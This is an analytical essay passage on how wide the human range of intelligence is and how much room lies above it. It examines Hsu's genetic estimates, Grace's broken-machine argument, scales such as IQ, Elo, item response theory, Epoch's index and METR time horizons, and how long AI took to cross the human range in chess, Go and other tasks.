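Quantitative genetics, which studies traits that many genes influence, provides an estimate of how much higher human intelligence could go. Hsu argues that existing human gene variants, combined in one person, could produce someone about 100 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability. *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, his popular version of the argument in Nautilus, gives this as an IQ of more than 1,000.

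Hsu assumes that ability is the sum of small effects from a large number, N, of genetic variants. If the variants are independent, the good and bad ones mostly cancel out within each person, so the number of good variants differs from person to person by only about √N. If N is 10,000, someone 1 SD above average has roughly 100 extra good variants. Hsu puts von Neumann at perhaps +6 SD, or 600 extra. Someone with all 10,000 good variants would be about 100 SD above average. Ordinary reproduction is so unlikely to produce such a person that it has certainly never happened.

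The square root matters more than the exact value of N. People cluster near the middle of the possible range because each carries a random mix of thousands of genetic variants, just as ten thousand coin tosses nearly always give close to five thousand heads.

But Hsu's own findings suggest a figure lower than 100. He reports that the variants that matter are mostly rare ones that lower ability, so an average person already has most of the good versions. In his example with 10,000 variants, the rarer, harmful version of each has a frequency of 10%.

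| Person | Harmful variants carried | Cognitive ability |
|---|---|---|
| Well below average | 1,100 | −3 SD |
| Average | 1,000 | 0 |
| Well above average | 900 | +3 SD |
| Von Neumann, on Hsu's guess | about 800 | +6 SD |
| Someone with no harmful variants | 0 | about +30 SD |

The first three rows are Hsu's, and the other two follow from them. A difference of 1 SD corresponds to about 33 variants, so removing all 1,000 raises ability by about 30 SDs. The figure of 100 SDs would be right if the good and bad versions were equally common, since the average person would then have 5,000 of each and an SD would be 50 variants. Hsu says he leaves out frequency for simplicity, but this roughly triples the answer. Thirty SDs would still be five times von Neumann's lead over the average person.

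The estimate of N is also shaky. Hsu's group compared the DNA of pairs of people and found about 40 more differences for each SD of difference in ability. If the harmful versions have a frequency of 10 to 20%, this implies between 8,000 and 16,000 variants. But two people in the sample differed at about 261,000 of the measured positions, give or take 1,500, and even after averaging over several thousand people the random error was 50 to 100, more than the 40 they found. Hsu therefore treats 10,000 mainly as a rough upper limit, because a much larger number would have stood out from the noise. If there were only a quarter as many variants, the headroom would halve.

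Hsu uses examples from farming to show that a population can move this far. Breeders in one experiment have selected maize for high or low oil content for more than 100 generations, and the two strains now differ by about 32 times the original SD. The strains moved in opposite directions, so neither is 32 SDs from where it started. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, and farm chickens lay almost one a day. Broiler chickens, which are bred for meat, have more than quadrupled in size since 1957. Probably no wild chicken ever laid as many eggs as a modern farm hen, and someone who had studied only wild chickens would have had no reason to think such a hen was possible.

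These examples show that the range within a population can be a small part of what its own genes allow. They don't show that intelligence would respond as oil content and body weight have. Making a bird larger or a kernel oilier may require only more of something already there. Running speed is constrained by joints, tendons and the mechanics of a stride, and intelligence may be constrained in a similar way.

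The biologist P. Z. Myers attacks the prediction in Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016). He compares it to turning every knob on a machine to maximum, and says Hsu has no idea what an IQ of 1,000 would mean. Hsu partly agrees with the last point, writing that it is "not at all clear" whether IQ scores mean anything in this range. He is confident only that such a person would be far more able than anyone who has ever lived.

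Evidence supports the assumption that effects add up. Relatives resemble each other in IQ roughly in proportion to the genes they share, and cattle breeders successfully predict milk yield by adding up small effects. Hsu also argues that when harmful variants are rare, any two of them seldom occur in the same person, so interactions between them contribute little to the differences we see. But this evidence comes from people who, in Hsu's example, carry between about 800 and 1,200 harmful variants. The prediction concerns someone who carries none, so, like Thorndike's formula with a large u, it extends a straight line far beyond the data.

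A second difficulty is explaining why evolution hasn't already spread the good variants. Slate Star Codex's *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor* (2016) argues that a variant that raised intelligence enough to help people reproduce, and did no harm, should have swept through every human population. The variants Hsu discusses haven't done so. One of them adds about 0.3 IQ points, and about 20% of both Europeans and Japanese carry two copies of the same version, which suggests that selection has hardly changed its frequency since their ancestors separated. An effect that small may be too weak for selection to act on. Alternatively, many of the variants may have hidden harms, in which case a person with all of them might not be brilliant but ill, infertile or dead.

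Even with a heavy discount, Hsu's argument is the best quantitative case for headroom, because it rests on room for improvement within the human brain's design. But it has no bearing on how much effort it would take to build a smarter AI, since an engineer can't improve a program by removing human gene variants.

### How widely people differ in performance

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and likely pace of AI progress, argues against the diagram by pointing to how widely people's abilities vary. On most tasks, human performance goes down to zero, since a person in a coma fails at everything. The group's impression is that people who can't do a task at all are seldom isolated cases, and that others fall all along the range from there to the world champion. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone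 scored 100. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have nearly the same design.

Critics on internet forums go further, arguing that in mathematics, music, programming and chess, the median practitioner is often closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. They also argue that the median person could not have made any useful contribution to general relativity.

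Much of this spread comes from practice. A chess master has played for thousands of hours more than a beginner, whether or not they also differ in ability, and AI Impacts itself says it is unclear how far such gaps reflect general cognitive ability. The general relativity example also uses the measure that Yudkowsky had mocked. That measure is all-or-nothing, so everyone except Einstein scores zero, however close they came.

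If the critics are right about the width, they have shown that the human range is large compared with the space below it. The diagram should then place the chimpanzee closer to the village idiot, or Einstein further from him. That doesn't tell us how much space there is above Einstein. The critics do suggest that in chess the best humans may be closer to perfect play than to the median player, which would leave little room above the human range. If the same were true of running a company or planning a war, the narrow-range reply would be much weaker, but chess, like Go, is weak evidence about either.

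The psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed the most widely used intelligence tests, tried to measure the width directly in *The Range of Human Capacities* (Wechsler, 1935). He collected some ninety sets of measurements. For each set, he ranked a thousand people from lowest to highest and divided the 999th value by the 2nd, leaving out the two most extreme people because such cases are unreliable.

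| Trait | Ratio of 999th to 2nd person in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Neck circumference | 1.53 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Learning a difficult substitution task | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than we usually believe. Stephenson (1936), in a review also titled *The Range of Human Capacities*, admired the work but found a flaw in the psychological ratios. At University College London, about 400 students a year took a timed intelligence test as part of the entrance examination, and the corresponding scores were 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. With more time and more questions, the clever students would have increased their lead, and the ratio could have been almost anything.

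A ratio means something only if the scale has a true zero. Temperatures of 36.0 and 37.5 degrees Celsius have a ratio of 1.04, but in kelvin, which start from absolute zero, their ratio is 1.005. Modern IQ scores have no true zero, and their average is 100 only because testers chose that number. On a normal distribution, the 2nd and 999th person in a thousand have IQs of about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If testers had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would have a ratio of about 3.7.

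This criticism doesn't undermine Wechsler's figures for weight, pulse and jumping, but we can learn little about minds from them. His method also leaves out Einstein and quite possibly the village idiot. The main problem is that he compared humans only with other humans. A ratio of 2.3 is narrow if possible minds differ by a factor of a million and wide if they differ by a factor of three, so his ratios don't support the claim that there is much room above human intelligence or the claim that engineers face a short path.

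His view of genius is more relevant to the weak-returns objection. According to Stephenson, he believed that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person but produces vastly more as a result. If so, returns to ability would be very steep near the top of the human range.

### Broken machines

The argument for the effort claim is roughly that the brains of the least and most able humans are almost identical, so the change that turns one into the other must be small, and engineers will make it quickly. Grace (2015) rejects this argument completely in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*.

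She asks us to imagine a yard full of rocket cars that look alike. Some do hundreds of miles an hour, and others barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Somebody could repair a slow one in an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work for a fast car. An amateur building his own car sees how similar the rocket cars look and decides that once his reaches two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as a rocket. But his car contains none of that design work, and bringing it up to that speed might take two centuries.

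In the same way, the most able humans may have better-built copies of a design that everyone shares. A severely impaired human has a working design with a fault, whereas an AI that performs equally badly may just have a poor design. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet nobody thought AI was about to surpass living humans when it surpassed dead ones long ago.

A reader objected that dead brains lack the most important feature of live ones, their electrical activity. Grace agreed and said her point was that brains that look alike can differ in ways that matter enormously. The reader also suggested that computers might quickly become better-built copies of one design. Grace replied that the best AI of the day is by definition the best that anyone has managed to build, and that it would be strange if a large research effort had a good design but only broken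 examples of it.

Her other argument explains why people would differ in ability no matter how hard it was to improve brains. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection gradually removes them. In the simplest model, the average number that people carry settles at the number of new ones per birth divided by the fraction by which each reduces a person's number of children. If each child is born with one new mutation that harms cognition, and each such mutation reduces a person's number of children by 0.1 percent, the average person will carry 1,000 of them. By chance, some people will carry 900 and others 1,100, and their abilities will differ accordingly. This calculation doesn't depend on how difficult it would be to design a better brain. Grace allows that we could learn something about that difficulty from the human range if the harm done by a typical mutation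 were closely related to the difficulty of a typical improvement.

I think this shows that the effort claim doesn't follow from the similarity of brains. The claim could still be true, because machines might move quickly through the human range due to how engineers happen to build them. We can only find out whether they do from the record of actual AI systems.

The broken-machine argument has no bearing on how far intelligence could exceed the human level. Grace told another reader that she thinks AI far beyond human ability is likely, but doesn't see how the similarity of human brains supports that conclusion. Her account of human differences also fits Hsu's surprisingly well. Both hold that people differ mostly in how many small faults they carry. In Hsu's example, the average person has 1,000 faults and even von Neumann has about 800.

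Alexander thought that mutations explain why people differ in intelligence, but not why the gap between a mouse and an average person seems immeasurably larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. He suggested that this impression may be wrong. On an imaginary scale of animal intelligence, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The human brain is so far ahead of other animals' brains that even a seriously faulty one can be better than a chimpanzee's.

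He tests this against brain measurements, with mixed results. Among 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450. Chimpanzee brains range from 275 to 500, so the gap between the largest of them and the smallest human brain is 550, not much more than the spread among the men. A measure that adjusts brain size for body size gives 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if we subtract (5 against 2) but smaller if we divide (a factor of 3 against 5), and nothing in the data shows which method is right.

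If Alexander's guess is right, the human range is wide and AI will need a long time to cross it. He still considers the guess bad news about how far intelligence can rise above the human level, because it would mean that evolution made humans enormously more intelligent than their ancestors in a short time. That suggests a mind is easy to scale up once it reaches a certain level.

### From similar brains to performance

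The similarity of human brains supports the headroom claim only if minds differ in performance roughly as much as they differ in design. Human performance would then span a small range because human brains are similar, and very different designs could perform far outside that range. We would also have to assume that some of those designs are better, since nearly all possible arrangements of matter don't think at all. To support the effort claim, we would have to assume that a small difference between two finished brains takes little work to reproduce in a machine, and the rocket cars are a counterexample to that assumption.

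The premise that similar brains must perform alike is also doubtful. Runners with nearly identical bodies have mile times that differ by a factor of four. Hsu's hypothetical person without harmful genetic variants would have the same brain design as the village idiot, yet would be further above von Neumann than von Neumann was above the average. Someone who believes Hsu therefore has a good argument for headroom, but has to give up this premise.

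If small differences between brains produce small differences in performance, Einstein and the village idiot are close in ability, as the narrow-range reply assumes. But if they produce large differences in performance, people already differ widely in ability, and the modest power of the ablest people becomes better evidence for the weak-returns objection. A defender of the reply could answer that small improvements to a mind would then make it much more able, so machines might become far more able than we are. The weak-returns objection allows for that, and denies only that the extra ability would bring much power.

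## Measuring humans and machines on a common scale

Yudkowsky's diagram has no units, so it can't show how far Einstein is from the village idiot. Defenders of the narrow-range reply, who claim that humans occupy a small part of the possible range, need a scale that includes both people and machines and on which distances are meaningful. Several such scales exist, but they give different widths for the human range, and some stop working just above the best human.

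### Ranks, intervals and ratios

Finishing places in a race are ranks, which show that the second-place runner beat the third but not by how much. Temperatures in Celsius have equal intervals, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but they lack the true zero that ratios require. Durations have a true zero, so a four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour task.

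To score an IQ test, testers rank a large sample of people by their results and fit the ranks to a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than 84% of the sample is one standard deviation above the mean and gets 115. Someone who does better than 97.7% gets 130. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes IQ scores as percentiles of a normal distribution. The testers chose that distribution, and a different one would keep people in the same order but change the gaps between their scores. The data therefore don't establish that the step from 130 to 145 is the same amount of ability as the step from 100 to 115.

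Suppose we measured running speed this way. The fastest of the world's 8 billion people would score about 195, or about 6.3 SD above average, whether they beat the next runner by a tenth of a second or by a minute. A car and a jet would both be faster than everybody, so the scale could not distinguish them.

An IQ of 1,000 is 60 standard deviations (SDs) above average. On a normal curve, about one person in 10^784 would score that high, and the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so the score has no meaning as a rank. Hsu's estimate that people could reach such scores avoids this problem because his SDs correspond to numbers of gene variants, but a count of variants doesn't define how well a person with them would think. IQ also has no true zero, so "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on this scale.

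### One model in two notations

In a well-known argument from internet forums, two models relate scientific output to intelligence. In the first, Einstein is only slightly more intelligent than the village idiot, but output rises extremely steeply with intelligence. In the second, Einstein is vastly more intelligent, and output is proportional to intelligence. According to the argument, no observation could distinguish the two, because they are the same model with different numbers on the intelligence axis.

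For example, ability could be written in notation A, where each extra point multiplies output by ten, or in notation B, where ability equals output.

| | Ability, notation A | Ability, notation B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least able person | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Average person | 102 | 100 | 100 |
| Most able person | 104 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| A machine | 110 | 10 billion | 10 billion |

Every row has the same output in both notations. In A, the human range is 4 points wide and the machine is 6 points above the most able person, so the human range doesn't look especially narrow. In B, the gap between that person and the machine is about a million times the width of the human range.

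The choice of notation becomes a problem when someone extrapolates beyond the human range. Suppose a forecaster predicts that a machine will be as far above the most able person as that person is above the least able. In notation A, the machine has an ability of 108 and an output of 100 million. In notation B, it has an ability of 19,999 and an output about twice that of the most able person. The forecaster's wording and the human data are the same in both cases, but the predicted outputs differ by a factor of about 5,000.

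This makes the straight line of the earlier sections more questionable. If output plotted against intelligence is a straight line on one scale, it is a curve on every other scale, except those that change only the unit or the zero. The claim that returns continue in a straight line beyond the human range is therefore about the scale as well as the world, and so is the claim that returns diminish.

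Some claims don't depend on how we number the scale. Renumbering it doesn't change the order of the four rows above. It also doesn't remove a plateau, a level of ability above which more ability brings no further gain, because a flat stretch of a curve stays flat. Evidence could therefore refute Chollet's claim that IQ stops mattering above about 130. The milder claim that each extra point matters less than the last depends on how the scale defines a point.

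One forum reply proposed a third model, in which a dozen evenly matched scientists each pick a line of research and one happens to pick the line that works. Unlike the other two models, it predicts that the winner will do no better than the others next time, which anyone could check by following the scientists' careers.

A scale of ability also becomes less arbitrary when it has to account for several outcomes. We can always choose the numbers so that scientific output rises in a straight line with ability, but that choice then fixes how the same numbers relate to chess results or earnings.

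It still makes sense to call the human range of ability "narrow" if something other than the ability scores sets the unit. In the model of ability plus noise, the unit is the size of the noise, which is the effect of luck and everything else besides ability on the outcome. The human range is narrow if people's differences in ability are small compared with the noise, and a machine is far outside that range if its lead is many times larger than the noise. Both are claims about how often the better competitor wins, and games provide a lot of data on that.

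### Elo ratings in chess

The Elo system, which the World Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted in 1971, defines distance by results. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives the rule: a lead of so many rating points corresponds to an expected share of the points in a series of games. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. In the version now in general use,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

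where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's.

| Rating lead | Expected score of the stronger player | Expected points for each point the opponent scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

A player's rating rises if their actual score over a series of games is higher than the sum of their expected scores, and falls if it is lower. FIDE makes these adjustments four times as large for beginners as for players who have ever reached 2,400. The formula is not perfect. Regan notes that players rated 200 points above their opponents actually score a little under 75%.

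Elo can also estimate gaps too large to test directly. If Anna's rating is 400 points above Ben's and Ben's is 400 above Carla's, the formula predicts that Anna would score 99% of the available points in games against Carla, even if the two never play. The prediction assumes that advantages multiply, so that Anna's ten-to-one advantage over Ben and Ben's ten-to-one advantage over Carla give Anna a hundred-to-one advantage over Carla.

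FIDE requires a rating of 2,500 for the grandmaster title. Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating in history, 2,882, in May 2014, and still led the world with 2,840 in March 2026, according to *Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List* (2026). Chess programs, known as engines, are far stronger. CCRL (2026), a team that runs matches between engines, rated Stockfish 18 at 4,103 in February 2026, based on 808,907 games between 562 programs.

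The 1,263-point gap between the two ratings isn't a valid measure of how much stronger the engine is than Carlsen, because the engines on this list earned their ratings against each other and not against people. An Elo rating has no absolute meaning, so two groups that don't play each other can have quite different ratings for the same strength. The list also covers fast games of Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in a shuffled order. If the gap were valid, Carlsen would score about one point in 1,400 games against the engine.

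Ratings differ even between lists of engines. In the forum discussion *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, a participant reports that most engines at the level of good amateurs are rated 200 to 250 points higher on CCRL's list than on a rival list, and blames the software that calculates the ratings. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has worked on engines, warns in *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* that rating gaps measured between engines overstate the gaps on the human scale.

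Laskos (2019), in *CCRL scaling versus human player*, offers a rule of thumb for converting an engine's rating to the human scale, which is to multiply its distance from 2,800 by 0.7. He was answering a question about engines rated between 2,200 and 2,700. If the rule also held far above that range, Stockfish would have a human rating of about 3,710, and Carlsen would score about one point in 150 games instead of one in 1,400. Either way, he would lose almost every game, so Stockfish is certainly stronger, though the size of the gap is uncertain.

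### Skill levels and piece odds

We can also use the Elo formula to count the levels of skill in a game. If one level is the lead at which the stronger player scores 75%, or about 191 points, then a weak amateur rated 1,000 is nearly 10 levels below Carlsen. Stockfish is between 4.6 and 6.6 levels above him, depending on whether we apply Laskos's rule. On this scale, the human range in chess is wider than the gap between the best human and one of the best engines.

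This counts against picturing humans as a tiny dot on the scale, at least in chess, though much of the human spread comes from practice, and perfect play limits how many more levels of skill there can be. It also means that comparisons among people are informative in chess. Someone who had studied only human players would have correctly predicted that a player rated 900 points above Carlsen would beat him almost every time.

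Other activities may have fewer levels of skill. A game of pure chance has none, because nobody can play it better than anybody else. Noughts and crosses has very few, because two careful players always draw. Contests for power may also have few, if they are as chaotic as Barak and Edelman believe.

The number of levels also depends on what we count as one contest. Suppose two players never draw and the better one wins 60% of single games, a lead of about 70 points. That player wins about 85% of 25-game matches, a lead of about 300 points. The lead grows, even though the players are the same, because luck averages out over more games. An AI that could make many small attempts to gain money or influence would therefore have a larger effective lead than one that had to risk everything on a single attempt.

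When a chess engine beats everyone, human players can still measure its lead by giving it a handicap. In a match at piece odds, the engine starts without one of its pieces, and the handicap that makes the contest even is the measure of its lead. Regan explains that, in the units engines use, a knight is usually worth 3 to 3.5 pawns, a rook about 5 and a queen 8.5 to 10.

In 2016 the chess engine Komodo beat grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura 2½ to 1½ while giving him a different small handicap, such as a pawn, in each game. In 2020 grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5 to 1 when it played without a knight. Engines have improved since, so a handicap that was enough for a grandmaster to win in 2020 may not be enough now.

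Handicap chess matches measure skill in terms of resources, which is closer to the question about power than a win rate is. An engine that would win nearly every even game can lose badly to a grandmaster who has one extra knight. A critic can argue that a new AI system would start at a much greater disadvantage against governments and companies. The comparison is inconclusive because nobody knows how a government's head start compares with an extra knight, and an AI system might gain resources through trade or persuasion, which a chess engine can't do.

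### Test questions and benchmarks

Most abilities aren't tested in tournaments, but item response theory, the standard mathematics of modern testing, treats each question as if it were an opponent. Livingston explains in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory* that this lets testers compare people who answered different questions, because the score accounts for the difficulty of each person's questions.

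In the common two-parameter model, the probability that someone with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the difficulty of the question. When θ = b, the chance of a correct answer is one half. The discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises as ability passes b. In an example from *Simulating LLM Evaluation Datasets Using Psychometric Models* (2025), a student with an ability of 1.2 answers a question with a difficulty of 1.0 and a discrimination of 2. The exponent is −0.4, so the student has about a 60% chance of being correct.

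This is the Elo curve in other units. When a is 1, one unit of ability corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The two-notations argument applies here too. If we replace θ by Θ = e^θ, and b by B = e^b, the odds of a correct answer become (Θ/B)^a. The new scale fits every answer exactly as well as the old one, but it has a true zero. When a is 1, doubling Θ doubles the odds of answering correctly, so "twice as able" has a definite meaning, but only because we chose a multiplicative scale instead of the usual additive one.

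To put people and machines on one scale of this kind, we need questions that rank in roughly the same order of difficulty for both, and such questions may not exist for every skill. Zhou and colleagues point out that AI models may solve very difficult college mathematics and still fail at some basic arithmetic. But *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments with additions and anagrams in which models' success fell along a logistic curve as the tasks became harder by a good measure of difficulty.

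The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies similar mathematics to AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI progress, fits a logistic curve to each of many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. It combines many benchmarks because, in its experience, a single one becomes too easy within one to three years. One version of GPT-5 mini has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on mock mathematics competition problems and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath, so stronger models still have room to score higher on FrontierMath.

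The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value follows from those two. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and there is no maximum. A model's value can shift slightly when new results arrive, even if its own results haven't changed. Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes those models look more capable than they are.

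The index is useful for comparing models, but it can't show how wide the human range is. Both anchors are AI models, so a score of 150 doesn't correspond to any kind of person. The index also averages over many tasks, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. A chess engine would be an extreme case.

### Time horizons

The evaluation organisation METR measures the abilities of AI models in terms of human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it then fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

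Doubling a model's horizon doesn't make the model twice as intelligent. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 69-step task about half the time. If its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, it completes a task of about 690 steps equally often. Its horizon is now ten times as long, and the cause could be described as a tenfold reduction in the error rate or as a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step.

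When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would therefore correspond to four doublings, or a 16-fold increase. A steady rise on the index is exponential growth in the time horizon, and neither is the correct scale for extrapolating to power.

A person doesn't have an obvious place on METR's scale. METR times people who have the skill to do the task, and someone without that skill might never finish. Romero and colleagues regard time horizons as progress because their unit is meaningful to people, but they object that the people METR timed are a narrow sample and that one measure of duration can't cover diverse cognitive tasks.

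By 2026 the best models had also reached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, so it needs tasks that the model often fails, and its current set no longer has enough of them. It could add longer tasks, but someone would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each.

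### How rare a skill is

Another approach rates a task by how few people can do it. Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions for rating a question's demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or above". They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and its ratings on a sample agreed well with the consensus of human raters.

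The levels are logarithmic, so each level requires a skill roughly ten times rarer than the level below. For example, a question belongs at level 3 if at least 95% of random groups of 1,000 people would include someone who could answer it, but fewer than 95% of groups of 100 would. About 3 people in 1,000 can answer the hardest questions at level 3.

An AI model receives an ability level on each scale in the same units. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail because its second ability is too low, and its surplus in the third doesn't help. They had 15 language models answer the questions, and the demand levels predicted success on new kinds of task better than rival methods that didn't use those levels.

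A separate scale, Volume, measures the amount of work in a question. Getting ten easy additions all right is harder than getting one right, although it requires no better arithmetic. Time horizons do not distinguish long tasks that are hard because they require deep thought from those that are hard because they offer many chances to make a mistake.

Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity on all these questions, so the tenfold steps were originally a rule of thumb, based partly on how many people reach each stage of education. Romero and colleagues tried to check them by collecting people's results on school and reasoning tests and asking several language models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly. From these estimates they calculated the base of each scale, which is the factor by which the share of people who succeed shrinks with each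 extra level.

| Scale | Estimated base | Effect of going up two levels on the share who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | divides it by about 1,000 |
| Attention | 17 | divides it by about 290 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 | divides it by about 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | divides it by about 26 |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | hardly changes it |

If the original scales were right, every base would be 10. Because the bases differ, a model two levels ahead of most people on one scale may be at the level of one person in a thousand, while the same lead on another scale means almost nothing. For social cognition, the relationship was even reversed, probably because the researchers had too few hard questions.

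The corrections are also unreliable. To test the method, Romero and colleagues gave the language models one group's results on a test, such as those of women or younger people, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took it. On a set of standard reasoning questions, the average error was only 3 to 4 percentage points. On an international school test of mathematics and science, it was 12 to 16 points, and the predictions correlated with the true results at only 0.5 to 0.7, while the groups' unadjusted results correlated at about 0.83. Language models also have more information about Western populations than about others, and Romero and colleagues found larger errors for culturally more distant countries.

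For the narrow-range reply, the scale's main limit is at the top. The world has about 8 billion people, so a skill that only one of them has is at about level 10. A task that nobody can do has no definite level based on rarity. Descriptions of higher levels could still be written, but their numbers would no longer correspond to a share of the population. Rarity therefore works well for comparing AI models with people within the human range but, like IQ, doesn't measure ability above it.

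### The best professional and the median professional

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, uses the gap between the best humans and the median professional as a unit for measuring AI ability. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that exceeds the best humans by twice that gap at virtually all cognitive tasks. It defines a superintelligent AI researcher similarly, using the gap between the best and median researchers at a leading AI company.

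This definition has advantages over IQ here. It refers to real work instead of test scores, and it compares people who have all trained for the job, so practice explains less of the gap between them than it would between an expert and a beginner. The scale also extends above the best human. Defenders of the reply who adopted this definition would have to say how much more a person gains from being the best in a field than from being a median professional, and there is evidence about that.

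However, "twice the gap" requires a scale with equal intervals. If we take a 2,500-rated grandmaster as the median chess professional and Carlsen, at 2,840, as the best human, the gap is 340 Elo points, and twice that above Carlsen is 3,520. A machine with that rating would take about 98% of the points against him. But we could equally well measure strength by the ratio of points that players score against each other, as in the last column of the Elo table. If the grandmaster has a strength of 1, Carlsen has 7.1. The gap is then 6.1, so the machine needs a strength of 19.2. That is an Elo rating of about 3,014, at which it would take only 73% of the points against Carlsen.

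Both calculations follow the definition exactly, but one gives an almost unbeatable opponent and the other gives a player whom Carlsen could sometimes beat. The definition is therefore precise only if its users also name the scale. In most professions they would have to invent one, since nobody keeps ratings of managers or diplomats.

### Whether intelligence has a single order

All these scales require that we can at least rank minds by intelligence. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that we can't. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. Goals and environments vary enormously, and no neutral rule fixes how much each should count, so equally reasonable formulas might give the same system completely different overall scores.

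This problem is less visible among people because we are used to seeing certain abilities together. AI systems have what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "strange intelligence", which combines abilities beyond any human's with failures few humans would have. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects and then mislabel a picture after a change too small for anyone to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such errors don't prove that a system lacks intelligence, since people fall for optical illusions. Language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but they may lack the other abilities that go with high scores in people.

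Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept much of this in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that intelligence isn't a single number and that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a single number either, and humans have still left chimpanzees far behind. They conclude that a similar gap could open between AI and humans.

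The two positions are compatible. If one mind is better than another at every task that matters, it is more able however we weight the tasks. The weights matter only in mixed cases, such as a brilliant mathematician who can't plan a week ahead. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will outperform us at virtually everything, and expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our minds work differently from AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that AI lead in the abilities that bring power. The comparison with chimpanzees doesn't show whether it will.

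If we can only rank humans and machines by ability, we can tell that a machine is above the human range, but not whether that range is narrow. Premise 1 of the reply therefore has to specify an ability and a unit, as in "humans differ by ten levels in chess". Nobody has a scale as good as Elo for the abilities most closely tied to power, such as persuading officials or running a large organisation.

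The objection also weakens the critics' inference. Their evidence is about IQ, which in people comes with a familiar set of other strengths and weaknesses. A machine may have superhuman reasoning without those other traits, or with much more of them than any clever person has. In either case, the careers of people with high IQs are a poor guide to how much power the machine would gain.

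## How long AI systems have taken to cross the human range

For skills that have no rating like Elo, we can try to measure the human range by engineering effort. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's diagram, Anna Salamon suggested placing minds by the design work it takes to build them. The closest proxy we can observe is the crossing time, the number of years between the first machine that matches a weak human at a task and the first that matches the best. If crossing the human range takes little of the total design work, machines should spend a long time below it and then pass through it quickly.

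### Games and photographs

AI Impacts has dated the crossing for a number of tasks.

| Task | Enters the human range | Matches the best humans | Years within the range | Years of attempts before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 (beginner) | 2006 | 49 | about 0 |
| Go | by 1987 (beginner) | 2017 | at least 30 | up to 19 |
| Draughts | about 1956 (beginner) | 1994 | about 38 | about 5 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | 1998 (beginner) | about 2019 (high professional) | about 21 | about 0 |
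| Detecting eye disease in diabetics | just below expert level | expert level | about 10, for part of the range | – |
| The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | lower champion level | 2011 | 2 to 3, for part of the range | – |
| Classifying photographs | 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 (trained person) | 3 | over 14 |

The history of chess, Go and draughts programs is the opposite of what the effort claim predicts. The programs played like human beginners almost as soon as they could play at all, then took decades to match the best human players.

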